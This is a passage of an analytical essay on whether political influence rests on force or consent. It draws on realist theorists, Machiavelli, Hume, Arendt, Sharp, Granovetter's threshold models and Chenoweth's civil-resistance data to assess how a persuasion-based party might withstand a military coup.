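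A similar calculation applies to force. Suppose a country has a million people and 5,000 enforcers, each able to detain ten people. Together the enforcers can detain 50,000 people, or 5% of the population. While people expect fewer than 5% to resist, anyone thinking of resisting expects to be detained, and most will stay at home. If 100,000 people resist, each has only a one in two chance of being detained. If 500,000 resist, the chance falls to one in ten.

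People's expectations of each other can therefore decide the outcome. Imagine that 600,000 people want the government gone, but each will resist only if the chance of being detained is one in four or less. Given the number of enforcers, each must expect at least 200,000 others to resist. If they don't, nobody acts, and the government survives even though most of the country dislikes it. If a rumour or a successful small protest convinces them that 200,000 will come out, all 600,000 may do so. The number of enforcers and the number of people who dislike the government are the same in both cases.

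Consent and force can also each make up for a shortage of the other. To control everyone by force, the government would need 100,000 enforcers, a tenth of the population and far more than most states could pay. If 80,000 people are angry enough to resist whatever the risk, its 5,000 enforcers are too few. A concession that satisfies half of those people leaves 40,000, whom the enforcers can control. This is the sort of bargain Gramsci had in mind, and it suggests that Streeck is wrong to treat consent as dispensable, because a government with some consent needs far fewer enforcers than one with none.

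The example treats all resisters as equal, which favours the government, because two thousand soldiers who change sides threaten it much more than two thousand students. The example also assumes that all the enforcers obey, and their obedience needs to be explained too.

### Can power do without a reserve?

Baldwin thought the comparison with gold rested on a mistake about money. He pointed out that most economists no longer believed gold gives money its value. Gold has value only because people want it. It had not been legal tender in the United States since 1933, and he thought it made more sense to say that dollars gave gold its value than the reverse. In August 1971, the month his article appeared, President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, and people went on accepting dollars. If force is to power what gold is to money, perhaps power does not need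 force either.

Baldwin argued that power can rest on many things, that none of them is the source of all the others, and that the role of force varies between societies and periods. He suggested that the closest political equivalent of money is the symbols of lawful office, such as titles, badges, uniforms and votes, rather than force. Someone wearing a stolen police uniform can give orders for a while because people respond to the uniform.

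This helps the advised party somewhat. People may obey an office for years because they expect everyone else to, without checking what backs it. The party holds all the titles, so people could accept its orders as widely as they accept paper dollars.

The dollar still had force behind it after it lost its gold backing. Americans had to pay their taxes in dollars, and American courts treated dollars as settling a debt. The government could enforce both rules by seizing property. Paper money without gold is therefore a poor example of something that circulates without force behind it.

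Force also differs from gold in what a rival can do with it. A rival who commands a battalion can arrest the ministers everyone was obeying, while someone who owns a great deal of gold cannot, just by owning it, stop a shopkeeper from taking another person's banknotes. Baldwin's claim that gold and force matter in a society because of people's attitudes to them is true of gold, but a locked cell holds a prisoner whatever the prisoner thinks of it. The attitudes that matter most for force are those of the soldiers and jailers, as Anderson allowed in noting that repression depends on the assent of those trained to carry it out.

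Baldwin's objection defeats the idea that all power gets its value from force, but it does not show that an actor with no force behind it could survive an attack by one that has some. Such an attack would be most dangerous when people disagree about whether legitimacy belongs to the wealthy, the clever, the strong or the side with the most votes. Baldwin wrote that no symbol of office is likely to be generally accepted in that situation. In a coup, the advised party would have the cleverness and the votes, and its rival would have the strength.

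The rival's own reserve of force would then be limited too. If it has 2,000 soldiers and each can hold ten people, it can hold 20,000, or 2% of the million. Once people expect more than 2% to refuse its orders, the risk to each person who refuses starts to fall, just as it did under the old government. The party's popularity may therefore matter more after the arrests than before. This calculation overstates the party's strength, though, because soldiers can shoot as well as arrest, and fear of being shot may keep far more than 20,000 people at home. The party's supporters also have to expect one another to act, and the leaders who could have called on them to do so are in prison.

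## Why do realists say that influence rests on force in the end?

Realists agree that persuasion counts for less than force once a conflict becomes serious, but they mean several things by this. People often run four claims together:

1. The origins claim: positions of influence began with force, even if their holders have since forgotten it.
2. The reserve claim: influence works because force is available behind it, whether or not anyone mentions it.
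3. The last-resort claim: force settles a dispute when argument, votes and bargaining have failed to.
4. The veto claim: whoever can use force can always cancel someone else's influence.

Only the last two claims describe a threat to the advised party. A historian might show that the party's rise owed nothing to force, and a survey might show that its supporters never think about the police when they vote. These findings would refute the origins claim and the reserve claim in this case, but a colonel could still arrest the cabinet.

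### The unarmed prophet

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, the Florentine official Niccolò Machiavelli wrote that armed prophets had succeeded and unarmed ones had come to ruin. By prophets he meant people who bring in new laws or a new religion, and his examples of success were Moses, Cyrus of Persia, Romulus and Theseus. He thought people were easy to persuade but hard to keep persuaded, so a founder needs some way to make them comply when they stop believing.

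His example of failure was Girolamo Savonarola, a friar whose sermons he had heard. In 1494 a French army marched into Italy, the Florentines drove out the ruling Medici family, and Savonarola became the most influential man in the city. He held no political office but got his way by preaching, and Florence adopted the large citizens' council he had argued for. Then the pope excommunicated him and threatened penalties that would have hurt Florentine merchants. In April 1498 one of his followers agreed to walk through fire against a Franciscan to prove that God was on Savonarola's side. The two parties argued for hours until it rained, and the crowd went home blaming Savonarola. A mob attacked his convent the next day. The government arrested him, and in May it hanged him and burned his body.

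Savonarola's fall supports the last-resort claim better than the veto claim, because he had lost much of his following before anyone tried to seize him. Machiavelli thought Savonarola was partly to blame for that loss. In the *Discourses on Livy*, he recalled that Savonarola had pushed for a law giving condemned citizens a right of appeal, then said nothing when the city executed five men without an appeal. The case also gives some support to the origins claim, since the Medici might have stayed in power if the French had not come.

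Weapons did not save the Florentine republic either. The council outlived Savonarola by fourteen years, and Machiavelli himself raised a militia to defend the republic, but the militia fled from Spanish troops in 1512 and the Medici returned. Machiavelli's list of successful founders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose people whose work had lasted, two of them legendary, and left out armed founders whose work had not.

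### Force in the background

Hobbes cared less about how rule began than about whether someone could enforce promises afterwards. In *Leviathan* (1651), he allowed that a state could start with an agreement or a conquest, and gave the ruler the same rights in both cases. He also counted eloquence and a reputation for power as kinds of power, so he did not think that influence depended on force alone.

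Weber gave the modern version in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He thought force was the means specific to states, though not the one they usually govern by. Most people, for instance, pay their taxes after the first letter from the tax office, and bailiffs visit only those who have ignored several.

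The reserve claim is hard to test because unused force leaves little evidence of its effect. The best cases are ones where people could call on the state and choose not to. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found in 1992 that New York diamond dealers sold very valuable stones on a handshake and took their disputes to their own arbitrators instead of the courts. A dealer who cheated lost his reputation and therefore his living. So some bargains can do without courts, although the dealers still needed the police to protect the stones from robbers.

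The same problem arises between countries. The Heritage Foundation's *The Role of a Strong National Defense* credits America's rise partly to its armed forces, though more to the influence and credibility they brought than to their open use. That may well be right, but the United States was also becoming the richest country in the world, and other governments had reasons to listen to it that were unrelated to its armed forces.

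### Does military power spill over into other matters?

In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (Art, 1996), the political scientist Robert Art tried to show how force held in reserve affects disputes that are not about security. He asked how "fungible" military power is, meaning how easily a state can use it for different purposes. Money is highly fungible because the same banknote can buy bread or shoes. Art thought that force was more fungible than most scholars believed, and that it affected non-security disputes in two ways.

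One is spillover, in which a military arrangement has economic or political effects without anyone having to negotiate them. In Art's main example, the Cold War, American protection made Western Europe and Japan less afraid of the Soviet Union and of one another, so they could more easily open their economies to each other and to the United States. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) gave a smaller example. After American forces protected Saudi Arabia from Iraq, the Saudis resisted pressure from other oil exporters to cut production and raise prices, and this resistance benefited the United States and other importers.

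The other is linkage, in which a government deliberately ties protection to something else it wants. West Germany depended on American troops during the 1960s, and Washington complained about what they cost. In 1967 the German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for American gold. The risk that the troops would leave was enough to secure this promise without anyone threatening to attack Germany.

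Baldwin disagreed with Art in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999). He had set out the basic objection twenty years earlier in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, where he argued that resources useful in one situation may be useless in another. A country that fails to get its way despite its weapons may be like someone with a great bridge hand who happens to be playing poker. Nuclear bombers can deter a nuclear attack, but they were little help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Some resources even become a handicap. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose.

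Baldwin was especially hard on attempts to add everything up. In 1975 Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, proposed this formula for a country's perceived power:

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

In Cline's formula, C stands for population and territory, E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for the will to pursue it. Cline gave the United States 35 units and the Soviet Union 67.5, partly because he scored Soviet strategic purpose at 0.8 and American at 0.3. The Soviet Union broke up sixteen years after he published these figures. Baldwin complained that the scores did not account for who was trying to get whom to do what. He thought analysts should assume that a resource works only in particular situations until someone shows otherwise.

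Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist theorist of the period, conceded in 1986 that power was less fungible than money. But he thought it was highly fungible for strong states because they have many kinds of capability. Baldwin later answered that rich people can buy more than poor people, but their dollars are no more fungible. He seems right about what the word means, though a weaker state is still at a disadvantage against a stronger one.

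Art's *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999) replied to Baldwin in the same issue of the journal. Art evidently still held his view, because he kept a version of the 1996 article in later editions of *The Use of Force*, a reader he edited with Waltz. He had never claimed that force was the most versatile asset, and ranked wealth and political skill above it. That is encouraging for the advised party, which has more political skill than anyone else.

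Neither side can easily measure how much military protection helps in other negotiations, because that would require comparing similar bargains made with and without it. The Saudis had enormous oil reserves and their own reasons to keep customers from switching to other fuels, so they might have resisted a price rise even without the war. Art's argument is most convincing where the weaker side badly needs protection, as West Germany did. Baldwin is right that this gives no reason to expect the same effect on a country that feels safe.

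Art's mechanism could also work against the advised party without a coup. A minister who knows that the colonels dislike a plan to cut the army's budget may drop it before anyone threatens him. If this happens often, the party will keep winning elections but lose on some important issues. Baldwin's objection helps the party less than it might appear, because a coup is a contest for physical control of the ministries, and soldiers have the resources it requires.

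### When other means fail

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian and former diplomat E. H. Carr divided political power into military power, economic power and power over opinion. He thought the popular press, radio and mass schooling had made opinion more important than ever, but he saw the three kinds of power as inseparable in practice. He was criticizing supporters of the League of Nations who had expected world opinion to restrain aggressors. The League condemned Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935 and imposed economic sanctions, but Italy conquered the country anyway. Carr argued that military power mattered most because war was the last resort between states, so governments judged one another by how well they would do in a war.

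Force used half-heartedly may settle nothing. *Rethinking Power*, which draws lessons for strategists from Carr, discusses the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The plan President Kennedy inherited included propaganda and political pressure but relied mainly on a landing by armed exiles. Kennedy did not want open American involvement, so he removed much of the landing's protection, including air support, and the invasion failed badly.

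Waltz went further than Carr in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wrote that between states force is the first and constant resort as well as the last. States have no government above them, so they must keep the possibility of war in mind even when negotiating about something else. John Mearsheimer, a later realist, compared a threatened state to someone who dials the emergency number and gets no answer.

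Inside a country there is normally an authority to appeal to, so the last-resort claim is less obviously true there. If the advised party and its rival disagree about an election result, a court can decide, and the police can enforce the decision. The claim applies to them only when the courts and police stop working or take sides. But the rival can help bring this about, and it also gets to decide when other means have "failed". After ten defeats it may conclude that elections have failed, even though each one picked the party with more votes, as it should.

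Even then, winning by force may achieve little. *Grand Strategy* (2025), from the think tank Defense Priorities, argues that the United States has repeatedly been unable to turn its overwhelming military superiority into political success. Waltz answered this sort of criticism by saying that calling a strong state weak because it cannot easily bring order to a small one is like calling a pneumatic hammer weak because it is no good for drilling teeth. He was defending the claim that armies matter, but he conceded that they are poor tools for governing.

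### Can force always cancel influence?

Keohane and Nye were not realists, but they came close to the veto claim in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They wrote that if a state ignores costs and can choose any instrument, the one with superior military force will prevail. Baldwin objected that force would sometimes fail even if it had no costs. He also wondered whether the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had strengthened communism in Eastern Europe, since it must have caused lasting resentment. That doubt was reasonable in 1979, but the invasion did end the reforms, and the Czechoslovak regime lasted another ten years after Baldwin wrote.

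The argument depends heavily on the phrase "ignores costs". Baldwin gives the example of a married couple in which the husband is physically stronger and better able to survive a divorce. If both are firmly committed to settling their disagreements peacefully, his strength may make little difference to who gets their way. Similarly, a general who finds a coup unthinkable has no veto in practice, however many tanks he commands. The advised party is safe only as long as every officer who could carry out a coup continues to find it unthinkable.

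The veto claim is less comforting to the strong if Hobbes is right. He thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Many more people can therefore end someone's influence than can replace it with their own. A lone assassin can remove a prime minister but has no chance of becoming one. Similarly, the rival may be able to end the party's run of victories but not to start its own.

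"Always" is therefore too strong. Force cannot make voters forget a good argument, and it cannot cancel a decision that people have already carried out and do not want to reverse. But the advised party depends on a few people who must study the situation, talk to one another and reach those who vote or negotiate. Soldiers could stop them by detaining the party's leaders and advisers, closing its offices and cutting off its telephones. People might still remember the party's influence, but the party could not use it to win anything for the time being. This narrower version of the veto claim is much harder to dispute, provided that the soldiers obey orders.

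### What governments said in January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Two days later Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, said on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026) that the real world "is governed by strength, that is governed by force, that is governed by power", and called these iron laws as old as time. He also said that the United States was running Venezuela, because American forces were stationed outside the country and Venezuela needed American permission to trade.

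Miller's argument is mostly the claim that influence rests on force held in reserve, backed by a recent demonstration of that force. He added that President Trump would not be setting Venezuela's bus fares, which is the kind of limit on the scope of influence that Baldwin had in mind. He also dismissed the idea of installing the opposition leader María Corina Machado, not because of her standing with voters but because he thought it absurd to expect the army and security forces to follow her.

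Trump was less blunt in an interview on 7 January, published in The New York Times' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He said that he believed in "the niceties" of international relations. Asked whether anything could stop him on the world stage, he named only his own morality and mind. He later said that his administration did need to abide by international law, depending on how one defined it.

Trump also wanted Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. A reporter pointed out that a 1951 agreement already let the United States send as many troops there as it liked. Trump agreed, but said ownership was "psychologically needed for success". Even a president with the strongest army in the world apparently saw a difference between having soldiers in a place and having title to it.

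The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, answered that the United States had no right to annex any part of the kingdom. Axios' *Trump's Greenland threats leave allies sweating* (2026) reported that other European leaders joined in a statement that only Denmark and Greenland could decide the matter. These were claims about rights, and none of them denied that America could take the island. Frederiksen also warned, in a clip on PBS News Hour (2026), that if the United States attacked another NATO country, "then everything stops".

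In *Davos 2026*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), challenged the realist claim. He recalled the Greek historian Thucydides' line that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must, and objected to people presenting it as inevitable. In Thucydides' history, Athenian envoys used this argument to demand that the small island of Melos surrender. The Melians refused, and Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Athens itself surrendered to Sparta twelve years later, too late to help most Melians.

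Carney rejected the idea that the strong must always win. He borrowed his counter-argument from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who thought that the kind of pretence Lukes recalled from communist Eastern Europe would begin to crack as soon as one greengrocer took down the slogan in his shop window. Carney thought legitimacy and rules would stay powerful if middle-sized countries used them together. Yet he also accepted that Canada needed more force behind it. He announced that it was doubling its defence spending by the end of the decade, and said that a country unable to feed, fuel or defend itself has few options.

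In 1971 Harold and Margaret Sprout described a military confrontation between Canada and the United States as too remote to be worth planning for, and Baldwin quoted them with approval. Baldwin advised judging power situation by situation, which depends on knowing which situations are likely. Carney told his audience that Canada could no longer assume its geography and its alliances would keep it safe.

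## What does force itself rest on?

Several writers reply to the realists that a ruler's force consists of other people's obedience, and so depends on what those people think. A colonel who wants to arrest the cabinet, for example, needs soldiers to block the doors, a technician to cut off the telephones and a jailer to keep the ministers locked up. If enough of these people refuse, his plan fails and the cabinet can have him arrested.

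### Why a ruler needs helpers

In *Anti-Dictator*, a mid-sixteenth-century essay, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people would serve one man with only two eyes and two hands. The tyrant's spies, soldiers and tax collectors all come from the population he rules. La Boétie concluded that the tyrant will fall if people stop supporting him, even if nobody attacks him.

La Boétie added that people would lose nothing by refusing to obey, which is wrong for anyone who refuses alone. A farmer who stops paying taxes while his neighbours keep paying will probably lose the farm. Refusing is safe only if nearly everyone does it at once, and La Boétie did not explain how they would arrange that.

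Later in the essay, La Boétie gave a better account of why people go on serving. He thought a tyrant's guards were mostly for show, and that guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved. A tyrant depends instead on five or six associates who share his profits, six hundred people who profit under them, and six thousand more who run the provinces and the finances. Counting everyone who gains even a little, he thought almost as many people benefit from a tyranny as would like to be free of it. If so, wishing for freedom is not enough to end a tyranny, because a large part of the country has something to lose.

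He also admitted that people often have to obey force. His example was Athens under the Thirty Tyrants, who took over after Sparta defeated the city in 404 BC. They fell within a year, but to armed exiles rather than to a population that had stopped cooperating.

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume argued more generally that every government must rest on opinion, because the governed always outnumber those who govern them and are physically stronger. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume meant the opinions that the government is useful, that those in power have a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property.

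Hume answered the objection that subjects obey out of fear by arguing that fear can strengthen an existing authority but cannot create one. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people by himself, so people fear him only if others will hurt them on his orders. Those others can't all be acting from fear of his physical strength either.

This is only partly good news for the advised party. Hume thought a government was very secure if either people in general or "those who have the force in their hands" believed it was useful. The party may have the support of people in general while its rival has the support of those who control the force.

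### What weapons can and cannot do

In *On Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt used "power" in an unusual sense, to mean people's ability to act together. A group has this power only while it stays together. Violence, by contrast, needs tools, and with good enough tools a few people can use it against many.

Arendt thought that governments had always had far better weapons than rebels, but that this advantage lasted only as long as soldiers and police were willing to use them. When they refused in Hungary in 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within hours. During the student protests in France in May 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to see his generals in Germany. Arendt remarked that he would never have had to leave Paris if giving orders had been enough. He went to ask for their support and made concessions to get it.

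Arendt accepted that force can defeat unarmed people. She wrote that violence can always destroy power but never create it, and that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin or Hitler. Hungary supports her on this too. Soviet tanks crushed the revolution within weeks, and what Hungarian soldiers thought made little difference to the tank crews. Arendt also saw that an army of robots would not depend on anyone's opinion.

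In *Violence*, the philosopher Richard Bernstein points out that Arendt praised Denmark as a rare wartime success for nonviolent resistance because of how the Danes opposed the deportation of Jews. Schelling used Denmark as an example of a people who had submitted to violence. Both were right, since the Danes could not end the German occupation but helped most of the country's Jews escape to Sweden in 1943.

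Arendt also thought that rule by violence eventually defeats itself. Terror works best when anyone might be an informer, because people are then afraid to organise, but they also can no longer do much else together. She believed that Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because it was about to paralyse the country. She may be right, but Stalin kept it up until he died in office, almost thirty years after he began to take control.

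### Refusing on purpose

The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, turned these ideas into advice for people who want to bring down a government. He listed six sources of a ruler's power:

1. authority, or how far people accept the ruler's right to command
2. the number of people who obey and help
3. those people's skills and knowledge
4. habits and beliefs that favour obedience
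5. property, money, transport and communications
6. the ability to punish

All six sources of political power that Gene Sharp identified depend on cooperation, including sanctions, because someone has to carry out the punishments. Sharp listed nearly two hundred methods of protest and refusal, from vigils to general strikes. He argued that rulers lose their power if enough people keep refusing despite punishment, and he therefore rejected the claim that the side with the greater capacity for violence necessarily wins.

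He is surely right about "necessarily", but the advised party would have reason to worry even if the better-armed side only usually won. Of the six sources, the party has an exceptional hold only on skills and knowledge. It could refuse to advise a government that had overthrown it, but that might matter little to a colonel who had seized power without its advice.

Sharp argued that refusal works only if it is widespread and continues under punishment. It also needs organisations that can act independently of the government, such as unions, churches and town councils. Without them, Sharp wrote, a united minority can deal with its subjects "one by one", using whichever police and soldiers are still loyal. Gramsci compared much the same institutions to trenches. A party that expected a coup would have good reason to strengthen such organisations, even the ones that often opposed it.

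Brian Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, was sympathetic to Sharp but thought his picture of rulers and subjects was too simple. Wages, rank, sex and ethnicity divide workers who might otherwise strike together, and some of them owe the government favours. In an office, almost everyone both gives and takes orders, so it is hard to separate rulers from subjects. Martin also noted that Sharp's theory works best against an obvious oppressor. If officers removed the advised party after ten straight victories, a good part of the country might not see them as oppressors.

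### How a few can control many

The realists answer that a large group has little power unless its members can act together. In the example of the country with 5,000 enforcers, 600,000 people wanted the government gone but stayed at home because each doubted that enough others would come out. Soldiers find it easier to act together because they have a commander and have trained for it. Arendt similarly thought that slave masters, though outnumbered, stayed in control because they were organised and supported one another, rather than because of their weapons as such.

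*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models this mathematically. An authority decides how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch people and how severely to punish them. Each person then decides how much dissent to express. The authority can always silence everybody by tolerating nothing, watching everything and threatening a severe enough punishment. Since nobody then speaks out, it never has to punish anyone. In a simulation with 100,000 people, an authority got a similar result by lowering its tolerance in steps. The strongest dissenters toned down their dissent a little at first to stay within the limit, then toned it down further each time the limit dropped.

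The model supports the realist view of what happens between a government and scattered individuals. But it assumes that people cannot coordinate and that they fully believe the threat of arrest. People believe that threat only if they expect the police to make the arrests, and the model does not explain why the police would.

### Why soldiers obey someone they dislike

Hume thought that somebody near the top must obey for a reason other than fear. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Rule by fear* (1983) that a ruler could hold power without any such person, because his subjects can obey out of fear of one another.

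Suppose a ruler has a hundred guards and all of them hate him. They have standing orders to arrest any guard who disobeys, including one who refuses to make an arrest. If each guard expects the other 99 to obey, he obeys too, because otherwise they will arrest him. If each expects the others to refuse, he has no arrest to fear, so he also refuses. The guards hate the ruler equally in both cases, and their expectations come true either way. Hume partly anticipated this when he wrote that a tyrant's power beyond his own strength rests on our opinion "or on the presumed opinion of others".

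Game theorists call a situation like this an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing course alone. The economist Kaushik Basu uses the idea to explain why laws work. He points out that a law is only ink on paper, and objects that economists usually treat the police as robots who enforce it automatically. In one of his examples, two citizens each either keep a rule or break it, and an official either fines rule-breakers or does not. The table lists the two citizens' payoffs, then the official's. Where only one citizen keeps the rule, that citizen's payoff comes first.

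| What the citizens do | Official does not fine | Official fines |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| One keeps it, one breaks it | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Both break it | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the official fines, each citizen does better by keeping the rule, getting 7 instead of 6 when the other keeps it and 1 instead of 0 when the other breaks it. When both keep it, the official prefers to go on fining, getting 1 instead of 0. If the official does not fine, each citizen does better by breaking the rule, getting 8 instead of 7 when the other keeps it and 2 instead of 1 when the other breaks it. When both break it, the official prefers not to fine, getting 2 instead of 1. Both patterns therefore sustain themselves under the same law. With other payoffs for the official, only one might survive.

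In Basu's view, a law works by shaping what people expect one another to do. A constitution that puts the army under the elected government works the same way. A captain obeys the prime minister partly because he expects the other captains to. Like the constitution, a decree that a general reads out on the radio is only words, but if the captains come to expect one another to follow him, they will.

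The general has his own problem, which the economist Roger Myerson has modelled. A leader has to promise rewards to recruit supporters, but once he has won he is tempted to break his promise. If a general offers ten captains a ministry each, they know he may need only three of them after the coup, so none of them can rely on the offer. Myerson found that a leader whom nobody can hold to account can credibly recruit only limited support. He does better if he gathers his supporters in a court that could remove him if he cheated one of them. So even a successful coup leader may have to depend on people who can remove him, much as La Boétie's tyrant depended on his five or six. An elected party has an advantage here because parliament and the voters can already remove it.

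### One officer in a hundred

If each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do, a very small change can decide whether a coup succeeds. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using the example of a crowd of 100 people who might start a riot. The same arithmetic applies to 100 officers whom plotters want to recruit for a coup.

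Each of 100 officers has a threshold, the number of others who must join before he will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one officer at each. The officer with threshold 0 joins first, which is enough for the officer with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the officer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If the second officer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first officer still moves, but nobody follows him because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the coup shrinks from 100 officers to one.

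Granovetter also gave a general formula. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by time t. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops where F(r) = r. He also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25%. If their standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the formula predicts that the coup stops with about 4% of the officers. If it is 13 points, nearly everyone joins. The average officer is equally reluctant in both armies, but the second has a few more officers who will join when few others have.

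This is encouraging for an actor whose only skill is persuasion, because it would not have to win over the whole army, or even most of it. If it persuades the right officer to hesitate a little longer, 98 others stay in their barracks. But that officer is hard to identify, since plotters hide their views and some officers may not know how ready they are to rebel until a revolt begins.

False news can have the same effect as a change of mind. In the earlier group, only one officer acted. If the plotters falsely announce on the radio that two officers have joined, and the two officers with threshold 2 believe it, they will join the first. That makes three, which brings in the officer with threshold 3, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the party still has a transmitter, it could stop this by quickly convincing the officers that only one of them has acted.

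Private talk can also start a coup. If the two officers with threshold 2 and the officer with threshold 0 in the same group agreed beforehand to act together, each officer with threshold 2 would have the two companions he requires, and the rest would follow without any radio. So a government that wants to prevent a coup has good reason to keep plotters from learning about one another.

Timing also makes a large difference. In the original group, persuading the officer with threshold 50 to wait for one more to join would also stop the coup, but only after 50 officers had openly revolted. Persuading the officer with threshold 1 to do the same would stop it after only one officer had revolted.

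The model counts a general and a lieutenant as one person each, though the general may bring ten thousand soldiers when he joins and the lieutenant thirty. Thresholds can also change during the day, for instance when soldiers see a friend shot. But the model still explains why armies that look alike can behave so differently.

In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, soldiers killed at least several hundred people, and a court martial sent Xu to prison. That December, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu gathered a crowd to applaud him, but part of the crowd began to jeer during his speech, which state television was broadcasting live. The army changed sides the next day, and within four days of the speech Ceaușescu was dead. Granovetter warned against inferring people's attitudes from the outcome, because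 two nearly identical groups can do opposite things. The events of 1989 therefore don't establish that Chinese soldiers liked their government and Romanian soldiers hated theirs.

### How often do unarmed campaigns win?

Unarmed campaigns often succeed against better-armed governments. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examines 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones (Wikipedia, "Erica Chenoweth").

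They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and through its own efforts. They excluded cases in which a foreign army removed the government. They also did not count Indian independence as a nonviolent success, because Britain's shrinking military resources had also played a part.

Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the greater success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to their size. Far more people will join a march than a guerrilla band, and soldiers are less willing to shoot unarmed people. In Chenoweth and Stephan's data, every campaign succeeded if at least 3.5% of the population took an active part. But reaching that share does not guarantee success. In Bahrain in 2011, a much larger share of the population protested, and the monarchy survived with the help of Saudi troops and a police force that had recruited many of its men abroad, who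 were less likely to have relatives among the protesters.

Chenoweth and Stephan also found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides, as Arendt and Sharp would expect. But it is hard to tell how much defections cause a government's fall, because soldiers also desert a government they think is about to lose. In Granovetter's model both happen, since the first few to defect cause the collapse and the last few only follow it.

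The data are good evidence against the claim that force always wins, but the 53% success rate should not reassure the advised party much. Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns failed, and the successful ones often took months or years. Most of them also faced long-established rulers. A party that soldiers removed yesterday faces a government whose officers may still be undecided, which could improve the party's chances.

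### Why they win less often now

*Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen since 2001. According to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, Chenoweth found that under 34% of nonviolent revolutions succeeded after 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones. The success rate of armed campaigns had fallen proportionally more, so nonviolent campaigns went from succeeding about twice as often as armed ones to about four times as often.

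The figure is much worse for the narrower group of mass movements demanding democracy. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of them have failed since 2010. This figure is probably more relevant to the advised party, whose supporters would be demanding the return of an elected government.

Greater brutality does not seem to be the main reason for the decline. Peace Science Digest summarises Chenoweth's finding that governments carried out mass killings against 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones between 1955 and 2013, and that mass killings of nonviolent campaigners had recently become rarer. But smaller-scale killing has become more common. Governments used some lethal violence against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006.

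Falling participation is a more likely explanation. Recent campaigns have attracted smaller shares of the population than earlier ones, and loyal police can handle a smaller crowd more easily. Chenoweth and Shay also found that protesters in mostly peaceful campaigns now more often commit some violence. That may frighten away cautious supporters and make it easier for soldiers to obey an order to fire, although protesters may also turn violent because the police attacked them first.

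Rulers may also have learned from earlier cases. Those who know what happened in Romania will hesitate to broadcast a crowd live, and they can pay their police well or recruit them from another region. Such learning is hard to measure, but if it has happened, success rates from the twentieth century overstate a campaign's chances today.

### What counts as nonviolent?

The sociologist Ben Case thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from these data. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025) quotes his argument that Chenoweth's original data compare armed struggle with civilian struggle, rather than violent tactics with nonviolent ones. To count as violent, a campaign typically had to cause at least 1,000 battle casualties, which the researchers later lowered to 25. The data did not measure riots, vandalism or sabotage, so a movement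 could burn down police stations and still count as nonviolent if it stayed below the casualty threshold.

Chenoweth and Shay's newer data partly answer this. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns* describes how they corrected known coding errors and recorded the amount and severity of violence on the fringes of each campaign. Researchers can now check whether such violence helps or hurts a campaign. But the 53% still can't be treated as a figure for purely peaceful campaigns, because the original data did not separate those from the rest.

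The data may also be biased because they leave out movements that were stopped while too small to be counted, such as one that police break up when it has two hundred members. If this happens more often to peaceful groups than to armed ones, the data make peaceful methods look better than they are. Chenoweth and Stephan asked specialists to look for campaigns they had missed, which helps with forgotten campaigns but not with ones that never grew. Many guerrilla bands also collapse early, though, so it is unclear whether the omissions favor peaceful or armed methods.

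Violent campaigns may also fail more often because people take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, and so face harsher governments. Chenoweth and Stephan replied that nonviolent campaigns kept their advantage after controlling for the type of government and its use of repression. Their reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because protesters know things about their government that data sets don't record, such as whether the local garrison commander has a daughter at the university.

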